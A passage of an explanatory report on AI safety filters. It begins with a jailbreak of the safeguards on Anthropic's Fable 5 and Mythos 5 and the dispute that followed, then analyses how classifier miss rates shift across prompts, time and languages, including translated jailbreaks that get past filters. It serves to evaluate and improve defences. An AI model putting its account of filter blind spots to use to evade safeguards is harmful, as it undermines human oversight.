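Administration officials and a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that its case concerned both the model and the company. They did not regard other models as national security threats, because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability. The source accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and overconfidence, and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

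The two sides then negotiated for more than two weeks. On June 26 the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1. CyberScoop reported that the agreement with the Commerce Department involved new guardrails and classifiers. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who described the government's work as helping to "analyze and approve" the model.

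The main technical change was a retrained classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. The 99% figure covers only that known technique, so it gives little information about new ones. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, examined the new safeguards and the old ones, whose filter had prompted the shutdown, and considered both extraordinarily strong.

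### Which parts of the quarrel were about scope

Much of the argument was about whether Fable 5 was supposed to block what Amazon's researchers had got it to do. The documents available on June 12 suggested that it was. The system card described blocks on potentially harmful offensive uses, including "dual-use" ones, and directed people who needed them to Opus 4.8 and its verification programme. ITPro reported that when Anthropic released the earlier Opus 4.7, it had also invited professionals who wanted to do vulnerability research to apply to that programme. Amazon's researchers therefore had good reason to think they had found a bypass.

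Moussouris thought the model was doing its job. Anthropic's fuller explanation of June 30 falls between these views. Anthropic said its classifiers were set to block such requests as a precaution, even though the requests were probably harmless. The launch announcement had warned that the safeguards would catch harmless requests. But neither the announcement nor the system card's account of the cyber safeguards distinguished vulnerabilities that any good model can find from those that only a Mythos-class model can. Without that distinction, an outsider could not tell a breach of the safety margin from a breach of the protection behind it.

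One test before launch had indicated that the boundary was unclear. ALICE, a company that tested very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, found that they inconsistently blocked marginal dual-use requests, although it could not get the model to complete any of the assigned harmful tasks.

The scope published later does not fully support Anthropic's position, either, because of the code demonstrating an exploit, which the company's June 12 statement did not mention. Anthropic later said that the technique had involved only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. But its published list classes exploit development as high-risk, and the company says in the accompanying text that it blocks automatic generation of exploits. The list makes an exception for vulnerabilities that other models can find, but no such exception for exploits.

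Anthropic can reply that this demonstration was trivial, since all eight other models it tested could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. That is good evidence that the code did little harm. It shows that the code was inside the margin only if a simple demonstration does not count as "exploit development", a term the list does not define.

Anthropic also published these categories after the event. The low-risk category includes finding vulnerabilities "that other models or tools can already do", which closely matches its account of the Amazon finding. The company may well have trained the classifiers on that distinction from the start, but publishing it beforehand would have let others verify this.

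An earlier scope statement would not have settled the whole dispute. The administration's complaint about Anthropic's attitude and Anthropic's complaint that the government had not followed a transparent legal process both had little to do with definitions. Anthropic also judged the danger by what the jailbreak had produced, while officials emphasised how capable the model behind the filter was. Someone who takes the officials' view could accept that Amazon's examples were harmless and still worry about what else the technique might get the model to produce.

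### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

To address the lack of a common standard, Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or common tools can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster |
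| Breadth | How many different tasks or targets it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work | Already public |

The first two axes describe what an attacker gains, and the other two how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Reviewers add up the four scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

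If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Reviewers can raise the final level above the calculated one, but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow and unreliable jailbreak revealed a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the problem.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would presumably be CJS-0. Asking a model to read code and fix it takes little skill, so the technique might score high on ease and discoverability, but those scores would not count. This makes sense if the technique gives attackers nothing new, because a jailbreak with useless output is not dangerous even if anyone can repeat it.

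It is hard to know that the gain is zero, because the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which weaker models could also find, are only a sample of what the technique can produce. If the same request worked on code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model could find, the gain would be much larger. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities of that kind, but the tests it describes cover only the examples in the report. To rate the technique, testers would have to try it on harder code.

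### A scope that moves as other models improve

The scale measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability from December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding it then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe because it would have given attackers something new. The same jailbreak today would provide no gain, because the vulnerability is famous and every scanner detects it.

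This is a sensible way to judge risk, because blocking help that a capable attacker can already get elsewhere mostly inconveniences defenders. But it is harder to base a claim about a filter on this comparison with what is available elsewhere, because Anthropic also uses it to decide which vulnerability searches count as high-risk.

Suppose a developer tests a filter on 40 vulnerabilities that no other model can find, and the filter fails to stop the developer's model from finding 4 of them, a miss rate of 10%. Six months later, other models can find 25 of the 40, including one of the 4 that the filter missed. Only 15 still count as high-risk, and the filter misses 3 of them, so its miss rate has risen to 20% even though the filter hasn't changed. With different numbers, the rate could have fallen.

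The comparison also depends on which models a developer includes. Five of the eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration were Anthropic's own. A developer that releases a model with a given capability can therefore help make it one that the developer's next filter may allow, rather than one it must block. If every developer reasons this way, the most permissive widely available model could set the standard for all of them.

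Classifiers also face a practical problem, because a request doesn't show whether the vulnerability is beyond other models. A filter has to estimate how difficult the vulnerability is, sometimes before its own model has found it, and the correct estimate may change after training. The large safety margin is partly meant to allow for this uncertainty.

Anthropic has since changed its policy on vulnerability discovery. The next version of Fable 5, Fable 5.1, is meant to block the same risky dual-use exchanges, but Anthropic says it will allow vulnerability discovery, as Opus 5 does. A tester using the older list would therefore count some permitted answers as failures.

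A developer could make such claims checkable by naming the models and tools used for comparison, their versions and the date. A claim such as "Blocks vulnerability finding beyond what these eight models could do in June 2026" would keep its meaning as AI improves. But it would become less useful as a policy, because the filter would keep blocking things that defenders could easily get elsewhere. The developer would then have to set a new threshold, test the filter again and publish a new claim.

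## Which inputs an error rate describes

An error rate is an average over a particular collection of inputs. If a test set contains K kinds of harmful request, the overall miss rate is

miss rate = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … + q_K m_K

where q₁ is the share of the harmful requests that belong to kind 1, m₁ is the filter's miss rate on that kind, and so on. As in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs, changing the shares changes the result even if the filter stays the same. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran Llama Guard, Meta's guard classifier, on several kinds of input. It caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. On a test set with nine direct requests for every jailbreak, it would catch about 91% of the harmful items. With the proportions reversed, it would catch about 36%.

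### Three kinds of shift

The inputs a filter receives in use can differ from its test inputs in several ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives standard definitions. In the table, x is an input, y is its correct label (harmful or harmless), and P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
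|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y\|x), the correct label for each input | Users invent new slang for an old insult |
| Label shift | P(y), the share of inputs that are harmful | P(x\|y), what harmful and harmless inputs look like | Harmful traffic rises tenfold, with the same kinds of request |
| Concept shift | P(y\|x), the correct label for an input | P(x), the mix of inputs | The developer starts allowing something it used to block |

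Covariate shift can change both error rates, because the filter may handle the new inputs worse. Label shift leaves both rates unchanged, since each is measured on only harmful or only harmless items, but it changes how many of the filter's alarms are correct. Concept shift can suddenly create errors without any change in the traffic. Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities was a concept shift. Customers can cause one too. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) tests guard models on custom policies, such as a ban on giving financial advice, and warns that such policies can directly contradict the categories a guard learned in training.

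Slang does not always fit into one row. A newly coined insult is a covariate shift, but an old word with a new meaning is closer to a concept shift. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which went from meaning ham to being a British political insult. Filters seem to perform poorly on both. In a pilot study for *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026), widely used moderation services, including Google's and Baidu's, detected fewer than 20% of 50 Chinese sentences that were toxic because of new terms or new meanings. The sample is small, but a detection rate below 20% is poor even so.

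### Base rates

The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful. It largely determines a filter's precision, the share of flagged requests that really are harmful:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the base rate, s is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f is its false alarm rate. The table shows what happens to a million requests when a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

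| Base rate | Harmful requests | Caught | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 90.6% |
| 47 in 100 | 470,000 | 446,500 | 530 | 99.9% |

The last row uses the proportion of malicious prompts in Fomin's benchmark. Test sets often have a proportion this high because testers need enough harmful items to measure misses. Precision on such a test set therefore gives almost no idea of precision in ordinary use.

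When harmful requests are rare, a filter's precision depends mostly on its false alarm rate. If 1 in 10,000 requests were harmful, a filter that caught all of them with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would have a precision of only 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about 50%.

Whether a precision of 9% is acceptable depends on what the developer does with a flagged request. If the developer banned accounts after one flag, more than nine in ten of those bans would be mistakes. If it only passed flagged requests to a weaker model, that model would answer one in a thousand honest requests.

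### Thresholds set on the wrong harmless requests

A developer who wants a false alarm rate of 5% usually collects harmless requests, scores them, and sets the threshold so that 5% of the scores lie above it. If α is the target rate, the threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. This threshold controls the false alarm rate for requests like the ones the developer collected.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how well such thresholds carry over to real users. They used four detectors that read a language model's internal signals and a simpler one that scores how unusual the text is, and ran each on four open models with twelve families of published jailbreaks. They set the thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. One detector,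 MTK, which compares a prompt with stored harmless and malicious examples, wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of ToxicChat's harmless prompts, depending on the model.

The pattern also appeared with other detectors and on another dataset, WildChat, where 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false-alarm rates above 5%. The small number of calibration prompts did not cause this, since MTK had fewer false alarms when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat.

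Recalibrating the threshold on real users' prompts reduced false alarms, but it also reduced detection. With Llama-2 and the Dolly threshold, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across the twelve families, with a false alarm rate of 23.6% on ToxicChat. After recalibration, false alarms fell to 5.4% and average detection to 57.0%. A developer who advertised "96.5% detection at 5% false alarms" would have measured both numbers correctly, but no single group of real users would get both.

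Detection rates also varied widely between jailbreak families, which the averages did not show. With Llama-3, the recalibrated MTK caught 95.6% of one family and 0.2% of another, even though the second family had an AUC of 0.918. AUC is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. A family can have a high AUC and still go almost entirely undetected if its scores are above those of most harmless prompts but below the top 5% of harmless scores. A small change in threshold can then greatly change the detection rate. With Llama-2, allowing 7.6% false alarms instead of 5.4% raised detection of the second family from 11.4% to 100%.

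Adding examples of a missed attack to MTK's stored set did not reliably help. With Llama-3, it raised detection of that attack from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, detection fell for both the targeted attack and the other families, whose average dropped from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who adds examples of one attack therefore needs to measure detection of the other families again.

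None of these tests involved attackers who adapted to the detector, so the figures are probably optimistic for a filter under attack. Cunningham and colleagues set the false-alarm rate using WildChat conversations, which avoids the worst of the calibration problem, although a company's own customers may differ from WildChat's users.

### Prompts unlike the training data

Guard classifiers often look nearly perfect in tests because the test prompts come from the same collections as the training prompts. Fomin measured this effect using probes trained on 18 public datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts. In the standard test, the training and test sets contained different prompts from the same datasets. In the stricter test, Fomin trained on 17 datasets, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset.

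With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in the standard test and 0.912 in the stricter one. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The drop was much larger on some datasets. On one, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Results also varied unpredictably with the underlying model. In a dataset of attacks on AI agents, probes on one model caught 98.9%, while probes on another caught 0%.

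A likely explanation is that the probes partly learn to recognise datasets. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe that distinguishes an old company email from a prompt in a jailbreak collection can often give the right answer without recognising harm. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. Fomin does not claim to have proved this explanation, since removing 14 suspicious features lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap, and the best gained 0.7 points.

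Leaving a dataset out of training and testing the filter on it gives a better idea of how the filter will handle the next unfamiliar source, but the result still depends on which datasets the tester chose. If they all resemble each other, the test will understate how much performance drops on unfamiliar sources.

A more direct approach is to write new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The strongest guard on the public prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

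These accuracies are hard to compare, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A guard that allows almost everything will do much better on the public set for that reason alone. Young's totals make it possible to estimate how many harmful prompts two of the guards caught in each set:

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) |
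|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | About 90% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | About 22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard's apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts, since the model was about equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's very large drop reflects a real decline in performance.

The cause of Qwen3Guard's drop is less clear. The guard may have seen the public prompts in training, which Young suspects but cannot prove. The new prompts were also subtler, and Young acknowledges that their author may have favoured styles expected to succeed. The result is good evidence that a 91% score on public prompts does not carry over to harder, unfamiliar ones, but it does not show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity.

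### Drift over time

*HALTT* (2026), which presents a historical lexicon of hateful terms, cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which hate-speech classifiers did much worse on posts written long before or after their training data.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and scored each by F1, which combines precision with the share of hateful posts caught. The best model overall, GPT-4o, scored 0.76 on hateful posts from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022. The researchers attribute declines like this mainly to changing language.

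Label shift probably explains more of GPT-4o's decline. One small model appears to have labelled every post as harmless, and its scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to about 29%. If so, GPT-4o caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while its false alarm rate rose from about 31% to 36%. Most of the fall in F1 would then come from the smaller share of hateful posts, which lowers precision even if the model behaves as before.

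The same study compared models' rankings on these posts with their rankings on four standard hate-speech benchmarks. The base rate matters less in this comparison because every model saw the same posts. The rank correlations were between −0.15 and −0.28, with 90% confidence intervals that included zero. This suggests that benchmark scores are a poor guide to which model will do best, though it is only weak evidence that good scores predict worse performance over time.

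*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested jailbreak detection over time, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. A single miss rate for the whole period would have hidden this increase.

Retraining largely solved the problem in this dataset. Each week, Piet and colleagues had the detector label the new prompts and then trained it on those labels, with no further human labelling. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. It worked because these jailbreaks changed gradually, so the detector could recognise most new ones from their resemblance to old ones. If the detector missed a completely new kind, it would then be trained to treat those prompts as harmless.

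Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector for new attacks. It combines a suspected jailbreak with known harmful questions and checks whether a language model answers them. The second detector caught some attacks that the retrained detector missed, but it missed a larger share of attacks overall (4.1%, at a 1% false alarm rate). The study covers only single messages that people wrote by hand, and it assumes that attackers do not know about the detector. Jailbreaks developed against the detector could change much faster.

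In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) improved a toxicity classifier by retraining it mainly on examples it was likely to get wrong. The share of toxic comments it caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on later comments from the same source, and from 71.1% to 85.2% on a different dataset that people had written to be difficult for classifiers.

A filter can go out of date even if users' inputs stay the same. If it is a classifier that reads a model's internal representations, an update to the model can change those representations. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated this by gradually altering the representations of a small Qwen model while keeping the classifier fixed. Performance barely changed until the alteration reached about 0.01 on the study's scale, and by 0.02 it was close to random guessing. At the largest alteration, decisions made with 90% confidence were correct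 only 56% of the time. Real updates may not resemble these simulated ones, but the result is a good reason to retest a classifier whenever its model changes.

### What a statistical guarantee requires

Some methods, such as conformal prediction, provide a guarantee along with the error rate. Suppose a developer scores 199 harmless requests and sets the filter to flag any request that scores above the 190th lowest. If the next harmless request comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10/200, or 5%.

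This argument needs no assumption about how the classifier works or how accurate it is, but it does require the new request to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the scores would not reveal which request came last. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, prompts from real users were not exchangeable with Dolly prompts, so an error rate meant to be 5% was 27.2%. A guarantee about missed harmful requests has the same weakness, which attackers can exploit.

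Selective prediction gives a guarantee only for the cases in which a system is confident enough to act. In the other cases it abstains, for instance by passing the decision to a person. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study systems that certify such a gate at a chosen precision, which here means the share of its decisions that are correct. The developer takes n fresh labelled cases on which the gate would act and counts the errors, E. The gate passes if

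P(Bin(n, α) ≤ E) ≤ δ

where α is the highest acceptable error rate, δ is the accepted risk of a wrong certificate, and Bin(n, α) is the number of errors in n independent cases at exactly that error rate. In other words, the gate passes if so few errors would be unlikely for a system that was only just unacceptable.

One example is a system that decides which online comments to block automatically. At a target precision of 90%, it could act on 97% of comments with one certificate for all of them, but on only 85% with separate certificates for each of five groups, because each certificate needs enough labelled cases. A safety filter would also need a certificate specifically for missed harmful requests, because if one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that allows everything is correct 99.99% of the time.

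Priye and colleagues then tested what happens when conditions change after certification. They used a system that sorts requests to a digital assistant by purpose. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they fit none of the system's categories. The target was again 90% precision. Coverage is the share of requests on which the system still acts.

| Change after certification | Remedy | Precision | Coverage |
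|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests rise to 30% of traffic | None | 75.3% | – |
| Same | Reweighting with the true proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Same | Reweighting with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident, correct decisions become errors | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% of confident, correct decisions become errors | New labels | No certificate | 0% |

Reweighting makes the old labelled cases resemble the new traffic. If out-of-scope requests go from 6.25% to 30% of traffic, each old out-of-scope case counts 30/6.25 = 4.8 times as much, and the others count about 0.75 times as much. This corrects for label shift when the developer knows the new proportions. In this test, however, the system then acted on fewer than half of the requests. With estimated proportions, it acted on more requests but missed the precision target.

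Under covariate shift, the developer can also reweight the old data by the ratio of new to old P(x), provided the old data include examples of every kind of new input. If a word did not exist when the developer collected the data, there are no old examples of it to reweight. Under a pure concept shift, P(x) is unchanged, so every weight equals 1, reweighting corrects nothing, and the developer needs new labels.

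The developer has to notice the shift to know that it needs them. In the same experiments, a monitor that had labels for 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% concept shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. A filter could therefore give many wrong answers before anyone noticed that its certificate no longer applied.

### Whether a system can tell that it has left its envelope

Out-of-distribution detection is the usual name for recognising inputs unlike those a system has learned from. Hodge and colleagues distinguish such inputs from those outside the operational design domain (ODD). For a car designed for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign with few training images is inside the ODD but outside what the model has learned well. The model may also have failed to learn some signs despite having plenty of training images of them.

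For a filter, a request in an unsupported language would be like the Chinese sign, and a request about an obscure toxin would be like the rare European one. A developer can exclude the unsupported language from its claim in advance, but if the claim covers all toxins, a failure on the obscure one counts against it. If a detector labels both requests only as "unusual", the operator can't tell from that label whether the claim covers them.

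Hodge and colleagues recommend setting numerical requirements for these detectors, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. Those numbers would again depend on the inputs in the test. Base rates also matter. Most of the unusual requests a chatbot receives are presumably harmless, so a filter that blocked them all would mainly block harmless requests from people with unusual interests.

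It is also possible to monitor traffic in batches. Xin and colleagues compare recent comments with an earlier reference batch in several ways. One monitor looks for changes in the text as a whole, by comparing the frequencies of short sequences of characters. Others track the classifier's average toxicity score, attacks on identity groups, and the classifier's uncertainty. For a comment with toxicity probability p, they measure uncertainty by its entropy:

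H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.47 when p is 0.9. If any monitor exceeds its limit, the system updates the classifier. In tests, the more specific monitors found harmful changes that the general text monitor missed.

These monitors have serious gaps. Entropy rises when the classifier becomes less certain, but in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* the classifier's confidence stayed high while its accuracy collapsed. The monitor that tracks missed toxic comments requires labels showing which comments are toxic. Xin and colleagues had those labels in their experiments but acknowledge that a live system might have to rely on delayed reviews or indirect signs.

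In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) of Microsoft try to estimate a guard's errors without labels from live traffic. Their method is meant for services whose privacy rules prevent staff from reading what users write. A second model takes each input and the guard's decision, and predicts whether the decision is correct. Faulkner and colleagues tested this on three open guards and 13 datasets, always predicting errors on a dataset that the second model had not learned from.

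The guards were correct 58%, 68% and 69% of the time, averaged across datasets. The best second models, versions of GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in the prompt, were correct 84%, 79% and 83% of the time when judging whether the guard was right. Cheaper models helped less and occasionally did worse than assuming that the guard was always right. Results also varied greatly between datasets. For Qwen3Guard, the GPT-5.4 versions did better than assuming the guard was always right on only six to eight of the 13 datasets.

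The second model's probabilities were more useful for ranking decisions than for estimating how many were wrong. Faulkner and colleagues obtained usable probabilities only from the cheaper models. When they ranked each guard's decisions by the best of these probabilities, between 37.5% and 52.0% of the decisions could stand with an error rate of 15%. The error rate for all decisions was 33% to 44%. But even the best-calibrated probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average, and Faulkner and colleagues advise against reading them as estimates of accuracy in use. They found the 15% point using the test datasets' labels. An operator without labels could rank live decisions but would not know where on the list the error rate reached 15%.

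CorrectGuard is in effect a second filter, because knowing whether a guard's verdict of "harmful" or "harmless" is right means knowing the correct label. Its disagreements with the first filter are a useful warning when the second filter is better or fails on different inputs. That may be why the weakest guard improved the most. If both filters mislabel an unfamiliar attack, they agree, so there is no warning.

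The alternative is for people to read and label a sample of current traffic. This works well for false alarms, because reviewers can look through the requests that the filter blocked, but it is far less practical for misses. In the base-rate example with one harmful request in 10,000, the filter allows nearly 999,000 of every million requests, and five of those are harmful. A reviewer picking allowed requests at random would read about 200,000 for every miss found.

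## How protection varies between languages

Language looks like an easy condition to state, because a developer only has to publish a list of names. But "supported languages" can refer to four different lists:

- the languages that the main model can understand and answer in
- the languages that the filter accepts, in the sense that it returns a verdict and not an error
- the languages in which someone has tested the filter
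- the languages for which the developer claims a particular miss rate or false alarm rate

A filter can support many more languages than it was trained or tested on. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) present an open guard classifier of the same name as supporting 100 languages, because its text encoder had already learned from text in 100. They trained the classifier to recognise harm in 13 languages and report separate scores for 17. Someone who writes to it in Khmer will get a verdict, but the paper gives no separate score for Khmer to help them judge how reliable that verdict is.

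### When the model understands more than its filter

If neither the main model nor its filter understands Amharic, a harmful request in Amharic will probably produce nothing useful. The danger arises when the model understands the request but the filter does not, because the model can then answer without the filter blocking it. This gap can widen even if the filter stays the same, for instance when the developer improves the main model's Amharic. Separate guard classifiers are especially prone to this gap because developers keep them small to save computation. A probe may be less prone to it because it reads the main model's own activations, but one trained mostly on English could still miss harm in other languages.

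Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, measured how the language of a user's request affects guards of different sizes. They gave 19 guards 1,220 actions that AI agents had proposed, each with the user's request and the agent's earlier steps. They translated only the request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic.

Every significant fall in detection occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Nemotron Nano 9B was the worst affected. Its detection rate for unsafe actions fell by 3.1 percentage points when the request was in German and by 7.4 points when it was in Amharic. Guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more safe actions instead. The false alarm rate of Nemotron 3.5 30B rose by 4.7 points in German and 5.0 in Amharic, but barely changed in French. The most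 capable models changed by about one point at most.

Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, but it also gave them when the researchers withheld the request, so its stability does not show that it understood the translations. The experiment probably understates the problem for an ordinary chatbot. The actions were the same in every language, and a guard could often judge them without the request, whereas a filter checking a harmful question in Amharic may have only the question to judge.

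### Translated requests, and models that fail most in English

Early research suggested that safeguards are weaker in low-resource languages, those with little text available for training. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that translating harmful requests into these languages got them past GPT-4's safeguards. In 2024, Deng and colleagues published MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, and found more unsafe answers in languages with fewer resources. Developers have since replaced the models in those studies, so the results are better evidence that the problem can occur than of how large it is now.

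The rule no longer holds for every model. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent MultiJail's 315 prompts, in all ten languages, to 16 closed models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most models at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each configuration. GPT-5.2 graded the roughly 1.9 million responses as safe or unsafe.

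Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English. The Grok models together gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often showed the older pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese. The 22 configurations include all 16 from Grok and all four from DeepSeek's single model, so they are not independent cases. Six of the 16 underlying models gave unsafe answers most often in English.

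Zhang and colleagues have no explanation of their own for the result, but they examined two possibilities. The first is that a model that cannot read Bengali also cannot give harmful help in it. They checked this for Grok and found that answers showing incomprehension were rare, and that removing them changed the rates by less than one point. The second is that prompts written in English work best in English. They consider this unlikely, partly because they found the same reversal in 22 of 53 configurations on a second dataset that its makers had translated differently.

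The study mainly measures refusal, and a separate classifier attached to the same model could be weak in quite different languages. Other trained behaviour may also follow the older pattern. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* that six open models endorsed users' opinions more readily in languages missing from their training. A developer therefore has to measure each language and cannot assume that English is the safest or the weakest.

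### Separating the language from the prompt

A higher rate of unsafe answers in Swahili could come from the language, from a few unusual prompts or from bad translations. To separate some of these causes, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the students are models and the questions are harmful prompts. The probability of a safe answer is

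P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is the same squeezing function as in a probe's score.

| Term | Varies with | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | How reliably the model answers safely in general |
| δ | Model and language | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English |
| β | Prompt | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| γ | Language | How much harder the language makes all prompts for all models |
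| τ | Prompt and language | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| α | Prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0. In English the model answers safely σ(2) = 88% of the time. If γ is 0.3 and δ is −0.2 for Swahili, the rate drops to σ(1.5) = 82% for a typical prompt and to σ(0) = 50% for a prompt with a τ of 1.5. Someone who compared only the raw results for the second prompt would attribute the whole fall from 88% to 50% to Swahili, although most of it is specific to that prompt.

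The method can distinguish these terms because every model received every prompt in every language. A difficulty that affects nearly all prompts and models counts towards γ, one that affects a single model counts towards δ, and one that affects a single prompt counts towards τ. The researchers fixed the scale by holding τ close to zero for 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages.

The model has no separate term for translation error. A bad translation changes one prompt in one language, so its effect is included in τ, along with cultural differences and anything else specific to that prompt in that language. Zhang and colleagues therefore had native speakers rate 945 of the translations afterwards, in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The raters judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and another 66 to have noticeable problems.

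Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it affected some of the most extreme values. The Bengali translation turned a question about hot-wiring a car into one about warming up a car. Some answers counted as unsafe may therefore be reasonable answers to a harmless question.

The fitted model also gives some information about untested languages. When it was fitted to nine languages and used to predict results in the tenth, the AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing. These predictions could help a tester choose which prompts to try first in a new language, but AUC measures only ranking, so it does not provide a miss rate for that language.

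### Two guard classifiers built for many languages

Astroware AI's *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes open guard classifiers trained on examples in English and 46 other languages. For an early version, the developers translated only the harmful examples. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers then translated a matching harmless example alongside each harmful one.

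*HaloGuard 1.0* tests the result on PolyGuardPrompts, a public set of about 29,000 prompts and answers in 17 languages, made from human-checked translations of English data and from real multilingual conversations. The table gives the results for the smaller of the two classifiers. The paper labels two of the rows "Indic" and "Southeast Asian", but PolyGuardPrompts includes only one language from each group, Hindi and Thai.

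| Languages | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% |
| Ten European languages | 1.0% | 16.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% |
| Arabic | 2.0% | 22.9% |
| Hindi | 5.8% | 68.5% |
| Thai | 8.7% | 62.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 1.9% | 23.9% |

The classifier wrongly flagged about two thirds of harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai, yet it also missed more of the harmful prompts in those languages than in any other. A version with five times as many parameters still flagged 60.7% of harmless Hindi prompts and 52.6% of harmless Thai ones.

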